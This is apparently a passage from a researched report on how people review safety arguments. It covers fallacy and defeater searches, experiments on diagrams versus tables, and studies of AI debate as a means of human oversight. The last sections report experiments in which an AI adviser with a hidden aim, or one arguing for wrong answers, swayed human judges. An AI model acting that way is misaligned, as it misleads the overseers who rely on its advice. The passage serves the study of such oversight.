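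Confirmation bias is less likely to explain why A and B missed so much. They were looking for fallacies and expected to find them, so it should have led them to report too many. Limited attention, different training in logic and different ideas of what counts as ambiguous are better explanations. Confirmation bias may explain why the people who wrote the safety cases, and whoever checked them before publication, missed the faults, but the study did not examine those people.

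The best-known critic of safety cases on this ground is Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who set out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and elsewhere. In a set of slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that it is always possible to make a case that something is safe, whether or not it is, and that people trying to prove safety will concentrate on the evidence for it. She adds that there is almost no evidence that safety cases work and that most of those she has seen in the literature are incorrect. She concludes that regulators should not certify a system based on an argument that it is safe. She prefers a form of hazard analysis in which engineers start from the ways a system could become unsafe, including accidents in which every part works as designed.

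Her objection also applies to the readers of safety cases. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, the safety researcher Andrew Rae reported her suggestion that a safety case leads the regulator to think like the people presenting the evidence, when the regulator should act as an adversary. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld replied by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from the same bias. His question is fair, but it assumes that these engineers are not badly biased.

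Several defenders of safety cases accept the main criticism, that writing one risks confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins regard that risk as credible, though they reject some other criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the belief that companies only write safety cases at the end of development. Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil platforms after Piper Alpha and later helped to set up Australia's offshore regulator, agrees in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that the danger is real. He says this is why the UK and Australia put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by the regulator. He also points out that fixed rules have the same weakness, because they imply that whoever follows them will be safe.

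Another reply is that faults are easier to find in an explicit argument. If a company's reasons for trusting its system stay in its engineers' heads, nobody outside can find the weak step. The fallacy study supports this reply. Two people with no expert knowledge of air traffic or geology found 45 faults in 33 pages, which they could do only because the reasoning was written down. But an explicit argument helps only if somebody does look for faults, and has enough time and the freedom to report unwelcome ones. Wilkinson was describing well-staffed, respected regulators, and a board reading its own company's safety case is in a weaker position.

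Hobbs has suggested that the notation itself may add to the problem. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) described an experiment on whether the choice of notation influences the structure of the arguments people write. Hobbs later cited this paper as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias, because the analyst sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. The experiment was about how people write arguments, so it does not show whether readers of a GSN diagram notice fewer faults.

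### Methods for finding the faults

In the GSN standard's review process, a reviewer tries to defeat the argument before auditing the evidence. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group acknowledges that the process comes from a 2007 workshop paper by Kelly. This order saves work, since a reviewer has little reason to audit the specifications for a training course if even perfect ones would not support the claim. It also gives the reviewer a stage devoted entirely to finding objections. Kelly offered the process as guidance, not as the result of a trial.

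A reviewer at that stage still has to know what to look for, so Greenwell and colleagues compiled a list of 33 fallacies from five general lists by philosophers and others. They grouped the fallacies by what an argument contains, so a reviewer who finds statistics can turn to the mathematical fallacies without learning the rest. One entry is arguing from ignorance, as in "no evidence exists that any other hazards pose a threat". That is a fallacy if nobody has searched for other hazards, but reasonable after a thorough search.

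The list leaves out deliberately deceptive arguments, on the assumption that safety cases contain none. It also leaves out hasty generalisation, although A had found it four times, because its definition was so broad that it covered most of the other fallacies. An earlier version of the paper, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight (2005), demonstrated the list on the same three safety cases, which cannot show how well it works on new ones. The 2006 study did not test whether the list helps reviewers. The team planned to test this in controlled trials, in which students and professional engineers would review a set of arguments with or without the list.

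Checking the logic alone would not have caught the worst errors in the Nimrod safety case. The statement that a fire suppression system protected the compartment was false, but it was not a fallacy. Searching for defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim, is broader because it also covers doubts about whether the evidence is true. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University grounded this search in eliminative induction, the principle that confidence in a claim should grow as people rule out reasons to doubt it.

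Hobbs's company, BlackBerry QNX, wrote six safety cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, and all six satisfied outside auditors. For the next certification, in 2018, the company asked its engineers to record every reason they could think of why the system might be unsafe, then tried to eliminate each one. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) reports that most of the doubts were unfounded, but more than twenty were real problems that the earlier cases had missed. The company had to ask its certifier to accept thirteen plans for fixing those it could not resolve at once.

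One example concerned an automatic check on new code. Programmers had to publish the results whenever they submitted a change for review. When the company asked whether they followed this process, they said yes, and an audit of randomly chosen changes supported this. When it asked whether they could think of any exceptions, some said that people did not always publish new results after revising a change. They had worried about this for some time but had never thought it serious enough to report. The company could find this problem only by asking the people who knew about it in a way that made it easy to answer, so better logic would not have helped.

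This is encouraging, but it is one company's account of its own work, with no comparison group. A seventh review of the same product might have found some of the problems whatever method it used. The result may be more reliable as evidence of the earlier audits' failures, since auditors approved six safety cases in a row without finding problems that, by Hobbs's account, an ordinary audit could have found.

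Others have tried to make the search more systematic. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, collected defeaters from six safety arguments, some of them their own for small drones, and sorted them into seven categories:

- logical fallacies
- changes or failures in the conditions of use, including human error
- invalid evidence
- missing or mistaken safety requirements
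- weaknesses in the system's design, such as having no backup
- deliberate attack
- uncertainty, including dangers that nobody has yet thought of

Each defeater is phrased as an "unless". For example, a drone's battery has enough charge to complete the flight unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. Most of these categories require knowledge of the system, so they are more useful to an engineer than to a minister. For the logical fallacies, Gohar and colleagues returned to three broad groups (relevance, acceptability and sufficiency). Greenwell and colleagues had abandoned those groups after finding that readers could use them only if they already knew what kind of mistake they were looking at. Gohar and colleagues warn that fixed categories may discourage people from thinking of new doubts, and they leave tests with users to future work.

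Decision-makers can use a doubt about a safety case only if they hear of it. In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar and colleagues propose a standard record for each doubt, based on a survey of 46 papers. A card states what the doubt is, who raised it and with what expertise, when it arose, which part of the system it affects, why it matters, how it was resolved, what risk remains and what should reopen the question. For Model M, a card might record that the tests on exploiting faults took place before the model's month of training in programming, that an outside tester noticed this, and that the developer dismissed the doubt without repeating the tests. A board member could understand this card without knowing any programming.

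The cards record both accepted and rejected doubts, which would make it harder for a company to leave awkward questions out of its summary. They don't reveal doubts that nobody thought of, and a company could fill in many cards for trivial doubts to look thorough. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two example systems to see whether they could be filled in usefully, and again left user studies for later. Other researchers now use language models to suggest defeaters.

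### Experiments on a similar method in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies have a method with much the same purpose as the search for defeaters, and researchers have tested it on people. Richards Heuer of the Central Intelligence Agency devised Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to collect support for the answer one prefers. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation. The ratings give each explanation a score for how much evidence counts against it.

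Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, randomly assigned 227 Canadian graduates to use either the method or their own judgement. The participants played analysts investigating gang activity. In each of six cases, they read evidence of varying reliability about a suspect and gave probabilities for two competing hypotheses. The researchers tested whether the answers were consistent. For example, the probabilities of two hypotheses that cover every possibility should add up to 100%, and cases with the same structure should get similar answers.

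The method gave no advantage on any of these tests. In both groups, people's probabilities tended to add up to more than 100%, and they changed their minds too little in response to the evidence. Those who used the method also treated uninformative evidence as if it favoured one side. The tests measured consistency rather than accuracy, and the participants were not professional analysts, but Karvetski and Mandel describe earlier experiments with similar results. In 2018 Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami found that intelligence analysts who used the method were less consistent than a control group and slightly less accurate. Whitesmith found in 2019 that it did not reduce confirmation bias, the problem it was designed to solve.

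Some training does help with related tasks. Mandel asked analysts to give probabilities for two hypotheses and later to choose between them. Only 53% chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable every time across eight problems, but 83% did after brief training in updating probabilities on new evidence. That training taught a specific calculation with a right answer, and reviews of safety cases seldom have a right answer.

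These results do not apply directly to safety cases. The participants in the 2020 experiment received ready-made hypotheses, whereas experience at BlackBerry QNX suggests that the main benefit of searching for defeaters is that people raise doubts nobody had listed. The search could well succeed where Heuer's method failed. But intelligence agencies had also thought that methods like Heuer's would probably help and almost certainly do no harm, and in some of the experiments people did worse with the method than without it.

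## Experiments on diagrams, tables and prose

Safety engineers have tested their methods on people far less than intelligence agencies have. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) found very little research on whether safety cases deliver their claimed benefits, although all three develop such methods. The main review they cite, by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill in 2017, relied on published literature, which contained very little systematic testing, and on interviews in which practitioners described their own work. One of the seven claims Rinehart's team collected is that safety cases organise information more effectively than conventional methods.

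Graydon (2020), in *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, turned such claims into narrower hypotheses. Under each one, a form of argument gives a particular group of people more of a particular benefit than an alternative would. Habli and colleagues reply that the result would also depend on the system and the company, and that no manager would pay for the same safety work twice just so researchers could compare the two.

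Testing comprehension takes only the same argument in two forms, some readers, and questions with known answers, so cost is a weaker excuse for not doing it. Michael Holloway of NASA wrote in 2008 that apparently nobody had compared notations for safety arguments in this way, and nobody appears to have published an experiment since then on how well readers understand GSN or CAE. Recent researchers have been more interested in having computers read the diagrams. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) is about language models that review GSN cases, and *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) is about analysing cases as networks. Meanwhile, Kelly's report that companies find arguments easier to follow in GSN is now widely repeated, and *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) gives it as the notation's key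 benefit.

The best available evidence comes from experiments on related documents, mostly models of security risks.

### Security risks as tables and diagrams

A security risk model records who might attack a system, which weaknesses they could use, what harm would follow and which measures would prevent it. In *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, Labunets, Massacci and colleagues gave students the same model either as a table or as a diagram in CORAS, a notation that joins icons with arrows. The students had about 40 minutes to answer 12 questions, such as which assets a hacker could harm. In the first of two studies, 69 students in Italy and Brazil each used one format. In the second, 83 students in Italy each used both formats, one for an online bank and the other for a healthcare network.

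Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi (2017), in *Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models*, repeated the comparison online with 61 professionals who averaged more than nine years of work experience. They added a third version, a plainer diagram that labelled every box with text such as "threat" instead of an icon.

Both teams measured precision (the share of a reader's answers that were correct) and recall (the share of the correct answers that the reader found). A reader who names one of five threats and nothing else has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%.

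| Readers | Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 students | Table | 86% | 89% |
| 69 students | Diagram with icons | 80% | 73% |
| 83 students | Table | 92% | 88% |
| 83 students | Diagram with icons | 82% | 68% |
| 61 professionals | Table | 92% | 92% |
| 61 professionals | Diagram with text labels | 83% | 77% |
| 61 professionals | Diagram with icons | 68% | 62% |

Researchers often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and treat 0.8 or more as large. Among students, the table's advantage in recall was 0.98 in the first study and 1.35 in the second, and its advantage in precision was 0.32 and 0.79. Compared with students who had the table, those with the diagram got about one more answer wrong out of every ten they gave and missed about one more of every five key items. The professionals'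 averages and spreads imply that the table's advantage over the icons in recall was about 1.3.

This result surprised the researchers, some of whom had invented a well-known graphical method. According to cognitive fit theory, people solve a problem more easily when the presentation matches the task. The questions were about links, which a diagram shows, so the researchers had expected the diagram to do better. Their explanation is that each row of a table also shows a link, from an attacker to a consequence. A reader can scan the column for every row that mentions the hacker. In the diagram, the hacker appears once, and the reader has to follow every branch from it. That would explain why the diagram hurt recall more than precision.

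The experiment with professionals has a serious flaw. In five of the 12 questions, people with diagrams saw terms that belonged to the table. The researchers discarded those questions for everyone, but people had already spent time puzzling over them, so the measured gap is probably somewhat too wide. The student experiments did not have this problem and found a gap in the same direction. Computer searches do not explain the gap, since 70% of the professionals with icon diagrams searched the document, about the same share as those with tables.

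Text labels seem to help, though it is unclear how much. The researchers treated the labelled diagram as equivalent to the table for precision, but their margin for equivalence was 12 percentage points, wide enough to include a gap of nine points. For recall, the table was clearly better than the labelled diagram, and the difference between the two diagrams was too uncertain to support a conclusion. According to Labunets and colleagues, Grøndahl, Lund and Stølen found in 2011 that 57 IT professionals and students preferred diagrams with some text to purely graphical ones.

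At least one comparison favours symbols over text. In *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019) gave two groups a diagram with notes about risk, shown as symbols to one group and as words to the other. Both groups understood the material equally well, but the group with symbols spent 23% less time on each task. This suggests that symbols can save time without loss of understanding. It does not contradict the results for tables, because both groups had a diagram.

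Training may matter more than format. Labunets and colleagues describe an experiment on business processes in which everyone understood the written version, but only students who knew the diagram notation well understood the diagrams. Board members and ministers will rarely have studied GSN. In another series of experiments, Stålhane and Sindre asked people to look for dangers that a description did not mention, a task closer to finding a gap in a safety case than looking up a threat is. Text helped them more with dangers that arise from what users do, and diagrams helped more with dangers inside the system.

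### Safety standards and attack trees

Safety standards are long, and engineers often find them hard to interpret. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Understanding of Safety Compliance Needs with Models*, de la Vara, Marín and colleagues (2017) gave 16 students extracts from two software standards, one for aircraft and one for railways. Each student read one extract as two pages of text and the other as a diagram, and had to identify 11 requirements in each. Their average score, which combined precision and recall, was 17% higher with the diagrams. With so few students, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the formats were equally good. An earlier pilot had produced mixed results.

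The text seemed to make it easier for the students to find the conditions under which a requirement applies. A safety case depends heavily on such conditions. De la Vara and colleagues suggested combining diagrams with tables.

Attack-defence trees look more like GSN than any of these do. The top box might be the goal of stealing the Mona Lisa, with boxes below it for entering the Louvre by the door or by the window. An alarm counters entry by the door, and a stolen password counters the alarm. In *Evaluating the understandability and user acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees*, Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2025) briefly trained people and then tested them, 25 online and 49 in a classroom, of whom they analysed 47. Most participants were computing or engineering students.

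| Task | Online group | Classroom group |
|---|---|---|
| Judge true or false statements about the notation | 78% | 81% |
| Answer yes or no questions about what a tree means | 91% | 92% |
| Extend or change a tree | 61% | 75% |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because someone who guesses on every true or false statement will get half right on average. If people guessed whenever they did not know, the online group knew the answer to only about 57% of the statements about the notation, and the classroom group to about 63%. Broccia and colleagues took their pass mark of 60% from Italian university grading. They had no group that read the same information as text, so they showed that people can learn to read small trees, but not that trees are better than another format.

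### Whether people know that they have understood

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with nine people who worked with safety cases, including two assessors from an American federal agency. Four said the diagrams were easy to understand. One assessor called them "really easy to understand from a high level". But when the participants rated the difficulties of using safety cases, they rated navigating and understanding large ones highest, especially when the case was a diagram. Both can be true because a reader can easily see that a claim has four boxes beneath it without knowing whether the boxes support it. Five of the nine advised adding text and tables to the diagrams.

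*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports similar results from a larger set of interviews. Seventeen of the 19 practitioners had used structured notations such as GSN. Many thought the notations helped to organise information, but four were critical. One complained that extra elements, such as context, distract from the premises and reasoning.

Interviews like these show what experienced people find useful, but they are weak evidence that readers understand what they read. Labunets and colleagues twice compared visual and textual methods of assessing risks before they tested comprehension. Both times, participants did about equally well with the two methods but thought the visual one more effective. Labunets and colleagues also cite an experiment on software requirements in which people answered as accurately with text as with diagrams and took considerably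 longer with the diagrams, but still preferred them.

Their own comprehension experiments add little evidence about which format readers prefer. They report that students rated the table and the diagram equally, but their manuscript gives the same averages and spreads for both formats on all eight rating questions. In the first study, separate groups of students rated the two formats, so the identical figures are almost certainly a copying error.

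The attack tree experiments directly tested whether people who find a diagram easy to use also understand it better. In the online group, people who scored higher overall also found the trees easier to use, but the larger classroom group showed no such relationship. A board that asks its members whether they found a safety case clear will therefore learn little about whether they understood it. Kelly's warning that elaborate pictures dazzle people fits these results, though none of the experiments tested it on a safety case.

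### One symbol with several meanings

A reader can also learn the symbols, follow every arrow and still misread the argument, if the notation itself is ambiguous. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, examined GSN's context symbol in Kelly's original thesis, in the 2011 version of the GSN standard and in later advice by Hawkins and others. Suppose that a context box reading "control system definition" is attached to the claim that a control system is safe. Graydon lists three ways to take it:

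- The system in use matches the definition. This is a claim, and somebody has to check it.
- The definition identifies which system the argument is about. This only clarifies the claim, so it cannot be true or false.
- The definition is background that the reader may consult. Its effect is unclear, because different readers could take different things from the same document.

The 2011 standard forbids authors to use context as support for a claim, which rules out reading context as something that somebody has to check. But Hawkins and his colleagues wanted authors to show that the context is appropriate and trustworthy, which makes sense only if context asserts something. The disagreement affects the whole argument, because context attached to a claim also applies to every claim beneath it.

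In the case for Model M, the context includes the statement that the public will use the model through a website. Two board members could leave the meeting having approved different top claims:

- Anna reads the statement as a limit on the argument. To her the top claim is: "If the public uses Model M only through the website, it gives a novice no substantial help."
- Ben reads it as a fact that a reviewer has confirmed. To him the top claim is: "The public will use Model M only through the website, and it gives a novice no substantial help."

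Suppose the company also plans to let customers download the model and run it on their own computers, where nobody can watch for misuse. Anna's claim may still be true because it does not cover the downloads, but Ben's is false. Neither will ask about the plan, because Anna sees nothing to check and Ben thinks somebody has already checked it. Graydon describes the same danger when two reviewers divide a large argument that has a list of hazards as its context. One thinks the list just explains a term, the other assumes somebody has confirmed that it is complete, and a serious hazard goes unnoticed.

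Graydon proposes that context boxes contain only definitions, in the form "term: meaning". A reader should be able to replace the term with its meaning wherever it appears without changing the argument. Anything that has to be true becomes a claim with its own evidence, which makes the diagram longer. For Model M, the author would have to add the sub-claim "the public can use Model M only through the website" and support it, which would reveal the plan for downloads.

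Graydon worked from definitions and published examples rather than testing readers, so nobody knows how often people disagree in this way. CAE avoids this problem because it has no context symbol, although people using it can still write vague claims.

### Safety arguments as text

Diagrams may also be less common in practice than the research suggests. According to *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024), GSN is very popular with researchers, but industry typically uses free text. The paper makes the same criticism of cross-references as Kelly and adds that readers struggle to find anything in a large text.

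Holloway, in *Safety Case Notations*, thought that better text could answer some of these complaints. He finds diagrams unappealing himself and suspected that other people who prefer words do too. He took a short GSN argument about a control system and rewrote it in five ways:

- Ordinary prose.
- Structured prose, in full sentences that name each claim, piece of evidence and justification as such.
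- An outline with numbered and indented entries. The labelled list for Model M is close to this.
- A proof in two columns, with statements on the left and the reason for each on the right.
- Nested brackets, in the style of the programming language LISP.

Holloway did not test any of these formats on readers, but his examples show that the choice of format can affect what an author writes down. The outline contains the claim that engineers developed the main protection system to integrity level 4, a grade of rigour, and the evidence for it. The proof has an extra line before this, stating that the hazards require level 4, which is the side-claim that makes the evidence relevant. The claim in the diagram is that engineers have eliminated or mitigated every identified hazard. The ordinary prose version mistakenly states that every identified hazard has been "identified or sufficiently mitigated",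 which is true of any hazard on the list. The same slip could occur in a diagram, though it might be easier to see in a short box.

Holloway predicted that text would eventually become the main form for safety arguments, with diagrams in a supporting role. Language models may help bring this about for reasons unrelated to human readers. *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023) used structured prose because the model produces text, and noted that people can convert the result into GSN. Hawkins argues that safety cases can improve substantially without any new notation.

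### How far the results apply to safety arguments

The risk model experiments mostly tested whether readers could follow a structure. Every question had an answer in the table or diagram, and readers didn't have to judge whether the model was correct. On a similar test about the European safety case for flying aircraft closer together, a reader could score full marks by listing all four premises beneath the claim about crew training, without noticing that three of them are irrelevant to it. Other experiments have tested the separate skill of judging whether a step is sound.

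The advantage of tables probably applies to simple questions about a safety case, such as which tests support a claim or which claims would fail if somebody withdrew a report. It is less certain for long arguments. A risk usually fits on one row, but a safety argument may have many levels, and a table would have to repeat the upper claims on every row. Labunets and colleagues expect diagrams to match tables when the relationships become complicated enough, but in their experiments the table also did better on the harder questions.

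A fair test would give people the same flawed argument as a diagram, a table and prose, and count both the flaws they find and the sound steps they reject. The designers would also have to settle a question Holloway raised, whether it is worse for an argument to fail to convince people of something true or to convince them of something false. For a safety case, the second mistake is usually more dangerous, and a format that people find easy and pleasant could make it more likely.

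Until somebody runs such a test, a short table beside the argument is a cheap precaution. For Model M it might look like this:

| Claim | Result | Date of test | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substantial help in finding faults | 4 of 50 tasks | 20 April | The version for release |
| No substantial help in exploiting faults | 6 of 50 tasks | 3 February | An earlier version |

A board member with no technical knowledge could find the flaw by reading down the last column of this table. But the author has to think of including that column, and an author who did would probably have repeated the February test.

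## Non-specialists judging arguments step by step

A table of dates helps a board member find only the flaws that dates can reveal. More often, the board member has to judge whether the evidence is good enough to support the claim. In 2020 the research organisation Ought tested whether people who knew nothing about a subject could make this judgement if each of them assessed one small step of an argument. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by William Saunders and his colleagues at Ought, describes the experiment. The arguments were about film reviews but had the structure of a safety case.

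### The film review experiment

For each argument, an Ought employee read a whole film review and wrote a top claim about it that they considered clearly true (a probability of at least 90%) or clearly false (at most 10%). The employee then built a "claim tree" of sub-claims and short quotations to support the claim. Another person who had read the review added quotations that might undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated the probability either that a sub-claim was true given the quotations, or that the top claim was true if all the sub-claims were.

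Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true top claims and 25 with false ones. At least four judges rated every step. For comparison, Ought also showed judges the top claim either with no evidence or with quotations but no sub-claims.

It combined the ratings using a weakest-link rule, under which a tree passes only if every step in it passes. A step passes if a chosen percentile of its ratings is above a chosen threshold. Choosing a low percentile gives the most skeptical judges more influence.

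One tree was about a film that China had banned. Its top claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had reached the whole world despite the ban. It had four sub-claims:

- The reviewer stresses what the film says politically about Chinese history.
- The reviewer stresses the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes how politically charged the film's reception was.
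- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

This makes five steps, four that each go from quotations to a sub-claim and one that goes from the sub-claims to the top claim. Suppose, with invented ratings, that the first four pass easily and that four judges rate the last one at 60%, 60%, 80% and 90%. The 25th percentile is 60%, which is above a threshold of 50%, so the tree passes.

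The top claim is false, because the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. If one judge had noticed that no sub-claim covers this and had answered 10% instead of 60%, the 25th percentile would have fallen to 47.5% and the whole tree would have failed, however strong its other steps. If the rating had used the median instead, it would have been 70% and the tree would have passed despite that judge's answer.

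### How well the judges did

In the results below, precision is the share of the claims accepted by the judges that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim alone (depth 0) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 100% | 8% | 55% |
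| Top claim and quotations (depth 1) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Top claim, sub-claims and quotations (depth 2) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 91% | 42% | 69% |

The top two rows include two extra trees that had too few ratings at depth 2. Precision at depth 0 was perfect, but only two claims were accepted. Rejecting every claim would have given 51% accuracy, so the arguments seem to have helped, but the gap between depths 1 and 2 amounts to one or two trees. Ought did not conclude that breaking the argument into sub-claims made a difference.

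Even these modest figures are flattering. Ought chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the results, separately for each depth, to get the highest recall with a precision above 80%. At depth 2 it settled on the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, which means that a single very doubtful judge could usually sink a tree. Other settings did much worse:

| Percentile and threshold at depth 2 | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
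|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile, 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th percentile, 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Median, 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

Anyone who used this method on a real decision would have to pick the settings without knowing the right answers.

The results were so sensitive because judges disagreed widely about the same step, as the two trained reviewers of the air traffic cases had. Judges also leaned towards belief, rating most steps above 50% on average even when the claim was false. The supporting evidence probably caused this, because judges who saw only the top claim gave a median of 50% to true and false claims alike. Some true claims convinced nearly everyone, but no false claim struck nearly everyone as false.

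A board member who already thinks the system is safe may judge the argument for its safety to be sounder than they otherwise would. In *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, Wolfe and Kurby found that people judged one-sentence arguments about spanking and television violence to be sounder when they agreed with the claim.

### Why missing evidence is hard to see

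Ought examined why judges went wrong at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, where they accepted nine of the 25 false claims. In eight of the nine cases, the judges did not notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. In eight, a single step was too demanding for them. Seven cases had both problems, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Ought's staff classified the errors themselves, with no outside check, but the pattern is strong enough to take seriously.

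The tree about the banned film suggests how this happens. The top claim mentions a political statement, worldwide distribution, a ban and the reviewer's pleasure, and all of these appear somewhere in the sub-claims, so a judge who checks them off will find nothing missing. But no sub-claim connects the pleasure to the politics, and the tree shows only the claims that someone has made. The task made this gap harder to notice, because judges had to assume that the sub-claims were true and so had little reason to think about what else the top claim needed. The opponent could not point it out either, because Ought allowed rebuttals only in the form of quotations and there was no sentence to quote that did so.

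The case for Model M has the same kind of gap, since the outline doesn't show where a test of the final version should be.

Short extracts can also leave out the evidence that would have changed a reader's mind. In one example, the false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotations from a review called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer was mocking immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the clues were scattered through the review. Ought estimated that in such cases a claim could look more than 60% likely from the quotation and less than 10% likely from the whole text. People who write executive summaries for boards make the same kind of selection.

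People seldom notice that they have read only some of the arguments. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 Americans whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another. Some read three arguments for each side, and others read only the three for one side. Both groups thought their information about equally adequate, but those who read one side were more confident in their recommendation (71 versus 65 out of 100). About 88% of those who read only the case for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of those who read both sides and 23% of those who read only the case against. When some participants who had read one side later read the other, about two-thirds kept their original recommendation, but their average confidence fell to 67.

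Engineers' diagrams can also lead people to underestimate risk. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, studied how people judge a fault tree with some branches removed. People should move the probability of the missing causes to the branch labelled "all other", but they move only part of it. A board that reads a list of hazards with one left out may likewise underestimate the risk from everything the list omits.

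Expertise seems to help people spot weak arguments. In a study described by the British Psychological Society, students spotted about 60% of them and psychologists nearly 80%. The psychologists took longer and were especially good at recognising the link between a claim and its evidence. The judges missed that link in the tree about the banned film.

Greater suspicion has a drawback, because judges at the same setting also rejected 12 of the 24 true claims. In eight of those cases, the person who built the tree had made a mistake, such as choosing an ambiguous claim. In six, the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect for a few short quotations. A weakest-link rule therefore leads judges to reject badly written arguments as well as bad ones. Erring towards rejection is often right for a safety case, since the author can repair a badly written case and submit it again.

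Ought listed several weaknesses in its experiment. The people who wrote the claims also built the trees and knew what the experiment was for, some judges saw more than one step of a tree, and the instructions changed during the experiment. Ought suggested letting opponents make points in their own words and cutting arguments into smaller steps, but it had not tried either.

### One adviser or two opponents

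Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for different answers and rebut each other, and a person who cannot check the facts decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In most experiments the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge does not know when.

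Early results were mixed. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) found that people answered questions about a text no better after reading arguments and counter-arguments. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used longer exchanges between human debaters, and judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing one adviser. In 52% of the cases where a single human adviser misled a judge, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

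Debate also did better than a single adviser in two recent experiments with AI debaters. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged (61% before, 60% after). Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate and fell from 51% to 49% with a single adviser. This second improvement looks larger than it is, because the researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief, and 58% is not far above guessing.

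The averages don't show how much influence a single adviser had. When the adviser in Rahman and colleagues' experiment was right and the judge had started out wrong, 75% of judgements ended up right. When the adviser was wrong and the judge had started out right, only 49% stayed right. Advisers were therefore somewhat more persuasive when they were right. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) found that an AI adviser with a hidden aim achieved it in 65% of decisions, compared with 30% when a second AI model privately warned the person.

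A company's safety staff are presumably right much more often than half the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation closer to this, using an AI model that answered three out of four questions correctly. The questions covered law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and participants were told that the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Of the 192 people who questioned the model, half first read arguments for both answers. They were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could easily be chance. Always accepting the model's answer would have scored 75%. But those who had read both sides did better than the others on the questions that the model got wrong.

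For a safety decision, how often a board catches unsafe systems may matter more than its overall accuracy. If nearly every system it reviews is safe, a board that approves everything will almost always be right, but it will also approve the unsafe ones. An opponent who argues against the safety case is useful for catching those, so an experiment that reports only overall accuracy can miss most of the benefit of having one.

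### What happened to confidence

Carro and colleagues found that a single adviser tended to make people more confident without making them more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a person gives and what turns out to be true (1 or 0). Lower is better, and answering "50%" every time scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after hearing a single adviser, worse than if they had always answered "50%", and 0.231 after a debate between two advisers, which is only slightly better.

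People's confidence after a debate still gave some indication of whether they were right. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 61% of all judgements after a debate were right, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of 75 or more out of 100.

Recchia and colleagues got the opposite result on calibration. People who had read both sides had worse Brier scores than the other group, who mostly deferred to the model with high confidence. People in the other group scored better because the model was usually right, and their scores would have been much worse with a less reliable model.

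In a second study, the same team gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes per question to check the model's answer online. Their confidence in the answer rose, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. People probably found support for some of what the model had written and treated that as support for its conclusion. Ten others who researched the questions without seeing the model's answer were about as accurate (73%) as those who had seen it (74%).

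### When style decides the debate

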